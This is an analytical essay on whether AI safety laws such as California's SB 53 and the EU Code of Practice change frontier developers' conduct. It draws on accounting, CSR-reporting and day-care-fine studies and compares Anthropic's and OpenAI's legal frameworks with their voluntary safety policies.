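The accounting evidence can't show whether a law makes companies promise less, because an outside body writes the standards and a firm worried about liability can't weaken them. A developer subject to SB 53 writes its own framework, so it can reduce its liability by promising less.

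### Which firms changed their activity most

The EU's 2014 directive on non-financial reporting produced a different pattern. It required large listed companies to report annually on matters such as their social and environmental performance, starting with the 2017 financial year, but did not require them to improve that performance.

*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) finds that companies covered by an EU directive on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting increased their social and environmental activities, even though the directive required them only to report on this work. The increase was concentrated among firms that had previously reported little and done little. This matters for SB 53, which also mainly requires large developers to publish a document. A duty to publish can change what a company does, perhaps because managers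 dislike publishing a report with nothing in it.

Here the law had the most effect on firms that had done the least, as it would if voluntary and legal motives overlapped. Firms that were already active had less to add. The same is true of the first invented company, where the law adds 35 points if the company has no policy and only 10 if it has one.

The accounting and CSR results can both be right, because Daske and colleagues measured how investors responded to firms, while Fiechter and colleagues measured what firms did. A mandate could make early movers more credible without changing their behaviour much, while prompting laggards to act. The CSR result is the closer guide for AI developers, since the question is about their conduct. It suggests that the law will have a smaller effect on a company like Anthropic, which had a detailed policy early, than on a covered developer that had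 none.

Some of the laggards' improvement could have happened without the directive, because a firm that scores unusually low in one year tends to score higher later whether or not anyone regulates it. Comparing them with firms outside the directive that started equally low would help to rule this out. Gains concentrated among laggards also don't show what the leaders did. If a few of the most active firms cut back to the legal minimum, as the replacement mechanism predicts, a rise among a larger number of laggards could hide the cutback.

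### Firms that waited until they had no choice

Many German firms adopted IFRS voluntarily before it became mandatory. *Incentives or Standards* (Christensen, Lee and colleagues, 2015) used that choice to sort firms by motive. Firms that switched early presumably expected to benefit, while those that waited for the deadline presumably did not. Both groups were in Germany and faced the same courts and regulators, which removes much of the difficulty that Daske and colleagues had with differences between countries.

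The researchers measured accounting quality. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the firms that resisted the standards had close relationships with banks and other insiders. Capital markets put little pressure on these firms to disclose much. A bank that lends to a company can ask the finance director for figures directly, so it gains little from better public accounts. The researchers concluded that incentives influence accounting quality, and that a mandate may not raise it at firms with no reason of their own to adopt the standards.

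Accounting standards leave a lot to judgement, so a firm can comply whether its footnotes are more or less informative. Daske and colleagues worried that companies would adopt IFRS "merely as a label", and expected weak enforcement to make this easier. They found modest trading gains among companies forced to adopt it, so the mandate had an effect in at least some places, but they gave more weight to firms' incentives and the surrounding legal system than to the standards.

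SB 53 leaves at least as much room. The German result supports the earlier judgement that one can safely assume a covered company will publish a framework, but not that its assessments will be good.

It also counts against a strong version of replacement, in which the law does everything voluntary motives used to do. If reluctant firms comply only on paper, they still do much less under the law than firms that had both the motive and the legal duty.

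But the German comparison is better evidence about firms' motives than about the effects of voluntary documents. A firm that adopted IFRS early because it needed foreign investors would have needed them anyway, and it might have informed them in some other way. Comparing willing firms with reluctant ones therefore has the same flaw as comparing Anthropic with a less cautious company.

### Changes that came before the deadline

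Both bodies of research contain evidence that firms anticipated the rules. Fiechter and colleagues found that firms began increasing their CSR activities before the directive took effect. Firms had known since 2014 that the first reports would cover 2017, so 2016 can't be treated as a year unaffected by regulation.

In the accounting study, moving the starting date reversed the result. Daske and colleagues estimated each firm's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for holding its shares. In the simple comparison with firms outside the mandate, the cost of capital for firms forced to adopt IFRS rose by 0.35 percentage points in the year it became compulsory. When the researchers started the effect one year earlier in their fuller model, it fell by 0.26 points. It fell by 0.90 points for late voluntary adopters and by 0.66 for early ones.

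Investors who foresaw better accounts in 2005 could have bid up share prices in 2004, and using 2004 as the "before" year then hides the improvement. An analyst who shifts dates without a prior reason could produce almost any result. Daske and colleagues had such a reason, and leaving out the year just before adoption moved their estimates in the same direction as shifting the date. They also estimated that firms' valuations rose by about 7 percent, which they considered too large to come from the accounting mandate alone.

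Late voluntary adopters raise a question of classification. They switched before they had to, but after they knew they would have to. Daske and colleagues point out that one could equally call them early *mandatory* adopters. Their trading costs fell by $47 per $10,000 when they switched, and whether that counts as a voluntary or a legal effect depends on the label. (Some of it may be neither, since a firm that volunteers early signals a wider commitment to openness, and investors may have responded to the signal.)

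A safety framework that a company first published in early 2025, after the EU had enacted the AI Act but before its duties began, is in the same position. However, it is harder to date when companies began to anticipate regulation in AI than in accounting. A government's announcement of an accounting mandate is a fairly clear event, whereas AI companies expected some kind of regulation from 2023 onwards without knowing which.

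### A fine added to an unwritten expectation

The corporate studies mostly suggest that making something compulsory helps or does little, but in one well-known experiment it made behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa between January and June 1998. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m. The contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, and in practice a teacher stayed behind.

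The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for pickups ten or more minutes late in six randomly chosen centres. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks. The averages below come from their published weekly counts.

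| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine begins | Weeks 9–16, fine continues | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled in the fined centres and stayed there after the fine had gone. The centres without a fine hardly changed.

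Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what parents learned from the fine. Before it, parents did not know what the centre might do if they were often late, and it could conceivably have refused to keep the child. The fine led them to suspect that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. They gradually tested this over several weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came late more often. They still believed this after the fine was cancelled, so they had no reason to return to their earlier habits.

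Many readers have preferred a different explanation, suggested by the paper's title, that the fine removed parents' guilt by turning a favour from the teacher into a service they could buy. If the fine backfired because of the information it gave parents, legislators can avoid the problem by leaving harsher consequences open, but if it backfired by removing guilt, any price might do the same damage.

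Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tested both explanations by asking people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks how they would behave in the day-care situation. Respondents said they would be late less when there was a fine, and their answers returned to the starting level once it was removed. The survey found very little evidence that fines displaced social motives, and respondents' concerns about the contract did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini's theory predicts.

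Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. People imagining a fine may give the answer that seems sensible, while real parents whose meetings run late have to decide whether staying is worth 10 shekels. I'd rely more on the field result for what happened in Haifa, and take the survey as a reason not to expect the same result elsewhere. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine works this way, and they find it easy to imagine that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

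Of the four mechanisms, this is closest to replacement, but in a harsher form than the one described earlier. The penalty replaced the norm and was less effective, so conduct was worse with both in place than with the norm alone. Company staff who once asked whether a release was safe might similarly start asking only whether it exposes the company to a penalty. The comparison is tempting because SB 53's penalties are small.

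I expect a weaker effect at AI companies, if there is one at all. SB 53 puts a dollar figure on one consequence of breaking a safety framework, but the others, including bad press, resignations and a stricter law, remain as uncertain as before. Parents in Haifa knew that the centre would notice every late pickup, while a company that skips a test may hope that nobody finds out. The parents also owed a teacher some consideration as individuals, and it isn't obvious that a company feels any comparable obligation to begin with.

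The weeks after the fine matter for a possible federal override of state AI laws. The earlier calculation of a policy's insurance value assumed that the first invented company would return to 70 percent after repeal, the level its policy had achieved before the law. If years of treating safety as legal compliance had weakened the policy and the company fell to 55 percent instead, the policy's expected contribution would drop from 10 points to 7, given a one-in-five chance of repeal.

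### Lessons for studying AI developers

| | Accounting standards | EU reporting directive | Day-care fine | AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | More than 3,100 firms in the sample | Large listed EU firms | Parents at six centres | A handful of large developers |
| Outcome | Trading costs and share prices | Social and environmental activity | Late pickups | Mostly the companies' own documents |
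| Start date | One main date, announced well ahead | Financial year 2017, known since 2014 | Week 5 | Several dates in different jurisdictions |
| Available comparison | Firms in countries without the mandate | Firms outside the directive's scope | Four centres without a fine | Smaller developers with weaker models |

The small number of AI developers is less of a problem than it seems. All six fined day-care centres in Haifa had more late pickups at the end of the study than at the start, and none of the four unfined centres did. If the fine had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance that the six centres with the largest increases were the six randomly chosen for the fine. Ten centres were enough to detect the effect because it was large and the researchers assigned the fines at random.

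In the accounting case, governments decided which firms had to switch, so firms in the same country were not independent cases. A sample of thousands of firms can therefore be less informative than it appears. When Daske and colleagues allowed for correlation among all observations within a country, which they call a very conservative approach, their results were generally insignificant. For AI, the number that matters is the number of laws, and there are only a few.

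The accounting results also depended heavily on the comparison group. When Daske and colleagues compared forced adopters only with firms in the same countries that had not yet reached their deadline, the gains in liquidity were largely insignificant. The gains were also weaker when the comparison group was only American firms. Both comparisons are flawed, because firms close to a deadline may already have been changing and America was carrying out its own accounting reforms. A study of AI developers should probably publish its results against several groups, because the choice of group can determine the result.

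Staggered deadlines help separate a mandate's effects from those of other changes. The accounting mandate reached companies at different times because their financial years end in different months, not because some were more willing to adopt it. Daske and colleagues used this to test whether trading improved in the months when more firms published their first IFRS accounts. A one-off court reform or a general boom in share trading would not follow that calendar. Trading did improve, as in their annual estimates, but the effect was considerably smaller and often too small to distinguish from chance. They regard this as probably their cleanest test, which suggests that the larger annual estimates included effects of other reforms.

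A law can also change how outcomes are measured. The accounting study estimates valuation by dividing a firm's market value by its total assets, and the new standards changed how firms calculated total assets. Reporting duties for AI create the same problem. Once developers must report safety incidents, the number of reported incidents will rise even if the true number falls, and the number of published risk assessments will rise because publication is compulsory. It would be better to use outcomes recorded by someone other than the company, as when teachers noted who came late.

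Totals can hide whose behaviour changed. The Haifa data counted late pickups at each centre, so they can't show whether more parents were late or the same parents were late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) considered the more detailed unit of measurement the main difference between *The Second Day-Care Center Study* and the original. For AI developers, the level of detail that matters is the individual commitment.

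Removing the fine was the most informative part of the Haifa study, but regulators almost never remove penalties deliberately. A federal override of SB 53 would, as a side effect, let researchers see whether companies returned to their earlier conduct, but only if someone had recorded that conduct in detail while the law still applied.

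## Comparing the documents written for the law with the companies' own policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish both a compliance framework and a company policy, so outsiders can compare the promises in the two. Each compliance framework roughly describes what the company would do under the law alone. It consists only of promises, but no other public source comes as close to showing this.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their promises

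Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the new document will "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy remains "our voluntary safety policy" and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

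The words "otherwise differs" matter because Anthropic's policy is stricter than the law on some subjects but omits others that the law covers.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would formalize what leading developers already did and citing the publication of its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Three months later, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law rather than using that policy. It describes the compliance framework on its *Voluntary commitments* web page, although the law requires it to publish the framework.

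According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy, because it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritizes most. Anthropic also writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so it could still rely on the policy in some cases.

OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, announcing that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation for how we define and operationalize our approach" to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The new document applies "relevant parts of that approach" to specific legal duties.

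OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that SB 53 requires in California. In the EU, it is the public summary of the full framework that OpenAI wrote for the Code of Practice. Signatories share their full frameworks with the AI Office, but the public can't read OpenAI's, so a gap in the summary doesn't prove that the full framework has the same gap.

### Comparing the documents commitment by commitment

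The comparison takes four steps:

1. Break each document into single commitments, and note for each the action, what triggers it and how firm the wording is ("will" or "may").
2. Mark each commitment as required by law, beyond the law, or outside the law's subject. A commitment is required if the company would breach the statute, or the Code it signed, by leaving it out.
3. Look for the same commitment in the company's other document, and record whether the wording there is stronger, weaker or missing.
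4. Check whether the company had already made the promise before the law applied.

The second step is awkward for SB 53 because the law fixes the topics but leaves most of the content to the company, so it is best to mark topic and content separately. For example, a large developer has to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, but setting a threshold at "the model helps a novice make a known biological weapon" is the company's own choice.

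| Where the commitment appears | The law requires it | The law doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance framework only | The law probably put it there | The company accepted a liability that it could have avoided |
| Company policy only | The company may be in breach, or may meet the duty in a document the public can't see | The policy may add something to conduct |
| Both | Either motive could explain it, and dates may help | The company chose the promise and let the law enforce it |

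Commitments the law doesn't require are especially informative when they appear in the compliance framework. By including them in a document that a prosecutor can enforce, a company shows some willingness to be held to them.

### OpenAI's two documents

Harmful manipulation is the clearest case, because the EU Code covers it and SB 53 doesn't. OpenAI includes it in the Frontier Governance Framework and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

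OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the companies' documents in detail, lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the three tracked categories in the April 2025 version. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports that critics complained OpenAI dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework that same month. Marchetti writes for a minor news site, but the Institute's list is consistent with the report. OpenAI therefore seems to have removed manipulation when no law required the company to track it, then brought it back thirteen months later in a document written for the law. The Code is by far the most likely reason it returned.

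OpenAI's added coverage of manipulation is thin. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be, and sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous ability. For manipulation, it gives no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code asks signatories for measurable thresholds for each risk they identify. The law appears to have changed which subjects OpenAI mentions, but there is little sign so far that it changed what the company tests.

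The other differences between OpenAI's documents show something similar.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Tiers 1 to 3 |
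| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Included, with reasons why OpenAI can't study them fully |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Included, without tiers |
| Safeguards tied to each level | Yes | No, only "appropriate" safeguards in general |
| Halt to development at the highest level | Yes | No |

In its legal document, OpenAI is firm about the risks its own policy already covered. It calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement, which its Preparedness Framework already tracked. The laws added risks to the list, but most of the developed content came from the voluntary policy. OpenAI itself credits METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies as one source of its approach.

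The lower definition of severe harm may not matter much either. The legal figure of 50 deaths is far below "thousands", but the model's ability triggers the extra safeguards, and the two documents draw similar lines there. In the Preparedness Framework, the High level concerns existing routes to severe harm and the Critical level concerns qualitatively new ones. In the legal document, Tier 2 for biological weapons is help with known threats and Tier 3 is help with new ones.

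SB 53 doesn't require either of the promises missing at the bottom of the table. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs tighter security and safeguards against both misuse and the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. In the legal document, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI considers acceptable.

The Preparedness Framework is less strict in at least one respect. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to risky releases by other developers, provided that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such exception.

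Some clauses in the document OpenAI wrote for the law closely follow its requirements. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The document also gives an oversight role to the directors of OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. Commitments like these are the safest to attribute to the law, though they deal more with procedures and paperwork than with the models.

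OpenAI's own policy also looks weak beside the Code in two other ways. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", whereas the Code requires independent evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI also gives no public estimate of when its models might reach higher tiers. METR (2025) included such estimates in a template framework that draws mainly on the Code, though it warns that the template may not fully match the Code. OpenAI's longer framework for the Code may address both points.

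### OpenAI's legal framework before May 2026

SB 53 had been in force for almost five months when OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. The May announcement doesn't mention an earlier document written for the law, but a dispute in February suggests that the Preparedness Framework may have served as one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated that framework as binding under SB 53.

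OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and disputed the group's reading of the wording. Nolan does not report OpenAI arguing that the Preparedness Framework was the wrong document, which would have been a simple defence if OpenAI had published a different one for the law.

The Preparedness Framework was probably OpenAI's legal framework from January to May. This is an inference from an argument that OpenAI apparently didn't make, and no public designation settles it. Marchetti describes the May document as the first in which OpenAI explicitly mapped its practices to both legal regimes, which is consistent with the inference.

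If the inference is right, the text changed legal status twice while its wording stayed the same. The Institute still listed the version of 15 April 2025 as current in mid-2026. That version was voluntary through 2025, enforceable in California for almost five months, and then largely voluntary again. Similarly, the Haifa day-care centres introduced and then removed a fine while the underlying expectation stayed the same. Researchers could check how closely OpenAI followed the text in each period, but they would have few releases to study. Any differences could also reflect the models becoming more capable or OpenAI's EU duties, which applied from August 2025 onwards.

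If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework, replacing it with a less specific document looks like a material change, for which the Act requires a published justification. OpenAI's announcement explains what the new document is for but doesn't present it as a revision of an old one. If the Preparedness Framework was never its SB 53 framework, it is unclear what OpenAI was relying on to meet its duty under the Act.

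The Preparedness Framework may also be partly binding today. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. No court has decided whether this reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework. California's Attorney General could argue that it does, and OpenAI could reply that the reference is only background.

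### Anthropic's two documents

The Institute compared the March 2026 version of Anthropic's compliance framework with the policy as it stood in April. The thresholds in the July version of the policy covered the same four subjects.

| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
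| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for known and for novel weapons | Tiers for known and for novel weapons |
| Sabotage by AI, automated research | A threshold for each | A tier for each |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Two exploratory tiers |
| Safeguards | Named measures for each threshold | Mostly a process for deciding whether to add more |
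| Internal use of models | Monitoring of AI systems and staff inside the company | Some internal uses, with other processes still in development |

Manipulation again seems to have entered through the law. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By March 2026 the framework included manipulation, which the Institute marks as new. Two companies that signed the Code put manipulation in their legal documents, left it out of the thresholds in their own policies, and called their approach exploratory, which is stronger evidence of the law's influence than either case alone.

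The thresholds for weapons and sabotage are the same in Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework, although the harms that define them differ enormously. The voluntary policy adds little on paper here, because the thresholds would remain in the compliance framework if Anthropic scrapped the policy. Anthropic published the compliance framework in December, rewrote its policy in February and updated the compliance framework in March, so it could have copied the thresholds in either direction.

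Anthropic's policy includes several specific safeguards that SB 53 does not require. For a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers (systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges), along with access controls, adversarial testing, bug bounties and security measures. For a model that could automate top-level research, it promises to log all critical AI development work inside the company and to publish risk reports that an independent outsider reviews.

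The compliance framework describes how Anthropic will judge whether more protection is necessary, mainly through monitoring after release and a bug bounty programme. If this were Anthropic's only document, an outsider could say very little about which safeguards it would apply. The legal text therefore sets a high floor for thresholds and a low one for safeguards. This means the voluntary policy can have only a small effect on thresholds, but its effect on safeguards could be anywhere from zero to very large.

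Anthropic's policy is firmer on some points than others. The company says it will maintain its existing protections against known weapons, but describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them alone. Counting everything in the policy as a promise would overstate how far it goes beyond the law.

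### One document or two at the other companies

It is harder to tell whether the other large developers have separate documents for the law. The Institute's table lists what each had published by June 2026, but a company with a single entry may have more than one document. For OpenAI, the table lists only the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published its legal document six days before the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

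| Company | EU Code's safety chapter | Documents | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | One for the law, one of its own | In the legal document |
| OpenAI | Signed | One for the law, one of its own | In the legal document |
| Google | Signed | One listed, updated April 2026 | Included, exploratory |
| xAI | Signed | One listed, from August 2025 | Not among its main risks |
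| Meta | Refused | Two listed, from July 2025 and April 2026 | Not among its categories |

Google appears to use its Frontier Safety Framework both as its own policy and to comply with the law. Comparing commitments one by one is much less useful in this case, because the document mixes what the law requires with what Google would choose to do anyway. Only the dates of its versions can help separate the two.

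Meta has two documents, but the later one, its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is labeled "Version 2" and looks like a successor to the first. The Institute doesn't describe either as the one written for the law.

Three of the four companies that signed the Code cover manipulation, and the one that refused does not. We would expect this if the Code led companies to add the subject, but five companies are weak evidence. Google's researchers may have wanted the category anyway, and a company that intended to work on manipulation may have found the Code easier to sign.

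The exception among the signatories, xAI, defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The text predates the signing of SB 53 and doesn't match the statute's lower figure of 50. The company may have a newer legal document that the Institute missed, or it may not have adapted the old one. It would be worth finding out which is true before treating xAI as an example of conduct under the law.

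METR lists twelve companies that have published frameworks, including Microsoft and Amazon. It is unclear whether either of these two has written a second one to comply with the law.

### The dispute over separate documents

Critics argue that a company with two documents gets credit for its detailed promises without being liable for them. Gallagher makes this argument for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calling Anthropic's compliance framework significantly thinner than its policy and saying that the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards. The law then enforces the vague document and leaves the detailed one voluntary.

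The texts mostly support this. OpenAI's later documents are divided the same way, with the safeguards for each capability level in the Preparedness Framework but not in the legal text. The Midas Project's February complaint rested on one of those safeguards. A watchdog making the same complaint about a new release would now find less support in the binding document. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI intended this, because the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin about nine weeks later, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to publish then.

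Gallagher may go too far in saying that Anthropic attached no binding safeguards. The Institute reads the March version as requiring safety arguments for its thresholds and mitigations for the weapons tiers. However, the measures the Institute lists are mainly the general process described above. The legal document seems to contain the promises, but in terms so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

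Gallagher expects the problem to survive outside auditing. An auditor who checks whether Anthropic followed its compliance framework will probably find that it did, because in Gallagher's view Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass. That would limit what the Illinois audits can show. Gallagher prefers the arrangement in accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that companies follow. For now, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

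The companies defend keeping separate documents because their own policies can then go further than the law. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the statutes, so it can apply to a dangerous model that falls below them. Anthropic points out that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" for something far worse than the statutory minimum. A single document would have to use both definitions, and readers might find it harder to tell which risks the company considers most serious.

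Liability is another argument for keeping a separate company policy, since safety staff can write down a goal there without risking a penalty if they miss it. Gallagher reports a related argument from Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules as a possible strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. A company policy can change as fast as the technology, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. SB 53 would have allowed those revisions in a binding framework too, as long as Anthropic justified the material ones.

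This defence depends on voluntary policies staying more ambitious when the law doesn't enforce them. The early evidence is unfavourable. In February 2026, two months after the separation, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't meet its safety standards. The promise was in its voluntary policy, not the framework SB 53 enforces, so protection from liability didn't preserve it. Anthropic cited competitors as its reason, and the law may not have influenced the decision either way.

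Google should serve as a comparison because it uses a single document, which would expose its most ambitious promises to enforcement. The Institute credits Google with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework, but also finds that it weakened its commitment to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta weakened theirs too, whether or not they had separate legal documents, so having a separate document doesn't seem to have made much difference to this commitment at least.

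The critics' argument also has a gap, because they assume that Anthropic would otherwise have made its full policy the binding document. The company might instead have cut the policy down before January 2026 and published only the short version. Outsiders would then have one vague document instead of a vague one and a detailed one, and they would have lost a public standard for criticizing the company. The detailed policy also keeps some legal force, since SB 53's ban on misleading claims could still apply to it.

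### Where the written comparison can mislead

A company can act more cautiously than an analyst would predict from its legal text or voluntary policy alone. OpenAI promises only that it "may" bring in outside experts, but the Institute's reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because of its varied work with external testers. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company restricted access to its Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed governments and banks.

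A company can also behave worse than its documents promise, but this is visible only when somebody can compare the documents with a release. Specific promises are easier to check than vague ones, so a company with a detailed policy will tend to face more public accusations than one whose framework commits it to very little.

The method also assumes that the document a promise appears in shows why the company made it. A company may put a promise in its voluntary policy rather than the legal document because it believes in the promise and would keep it under any law, or because its lawyers didn't want to defend it in court. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which ones are needed. Its choice of what to include is evidence about the liability OpenAI will accept, which is different from what its safety staff would do without a policy.

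Companies can also later move promises from their own policies into the documents written for the law, as Anthropic did with its security audits. This can change a promise's legal status without changing its wording. A researcher comparing the documents would have counted the audits as a voluntary commitment before the move and a legal one after it, even if the auditors had done the same work throughout.

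## Comparing practice before and after the laws, and between covered and uncovered cases

The companies' documents show what they promise. Finding out whether the laws changed what they do requires a measurement of practice from before the duties began, one from after, and a comparison group that the laws did not cover. All three exist for AI developers, but only in rough form.

### Practice before the duties began

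In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper was published on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code appeared and three weeks before the EU duties began.

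A signatory that now does what one of those measures requires may therefore be continuing an earlier practice. But a passage can be relevant without meeting the requirement. For example, a company's statement that it "may" consult outside experts counts as a passage on external evaluation but falls well short of what the final Code requires. And if only five companies out of more than a dozen had anything on a measure, the law could still have changed what the others did.

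In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a law could triple the median score by requiring only commitments that some company had already written down.

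These scores are a poor baseline for conduct because they cover only the text of the frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in a draft of the framework, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published on 20 August 2025, eighteen days after the EU duties began to apply.

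*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The paper split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

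Some practices had more room to improve than the average suggests. Every company already reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, so a law requiring such reports would appear to have no effect. Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero, and 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A legal effect would be easiest to see in areas like these, although a company can also score zero on security because it has good reason to keep its arrangements secret.

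Small changes in such scores mean little, because the two researchers who separately scored every company at first agreed on only 76 percent of the 480 judgements. The average score for watermarking was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

The study also shows how hard it is to tell whether a commitment caused the conduct that followed it. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed that September scored 45. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether it changed anything. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to a framework, but not to say which practices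 they adopted because of the law.

### What moved in 2026

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year, and the editions happen to fall between the legal dates. It finished scoring one edition in early July 2025, before any of the duties applied. It published the next in December 2025, when the EU duties were in force but SB 53 was not. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the AI Office could impose fines.

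A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, and the Institute averages the grades on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3. Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions.

| Company | EU Code's safety chapter | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
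| xAI | Signed | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta | Refused | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | No public position | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Seven of the eight companies' scores fell, though those of the top three hardly changed. Grades for safety frameworks held up better than grades for risk assessment, which covers the tests companies actually run. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B−, while its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+. OpenAI's framework grade stayed at C+, and its risk assessment grade also fell from B to C+. Risk assessment grades fell at six of the eight companies and rose only at Meta.

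The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't show better testing in the first months of SB 53, but it is a crude measure of that. The Institute carried over 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, which have little to do with safety frameworks and could have lowered the overall scores. One panellist was new, and reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. For the first time, xAI didn't return the Institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence about it.

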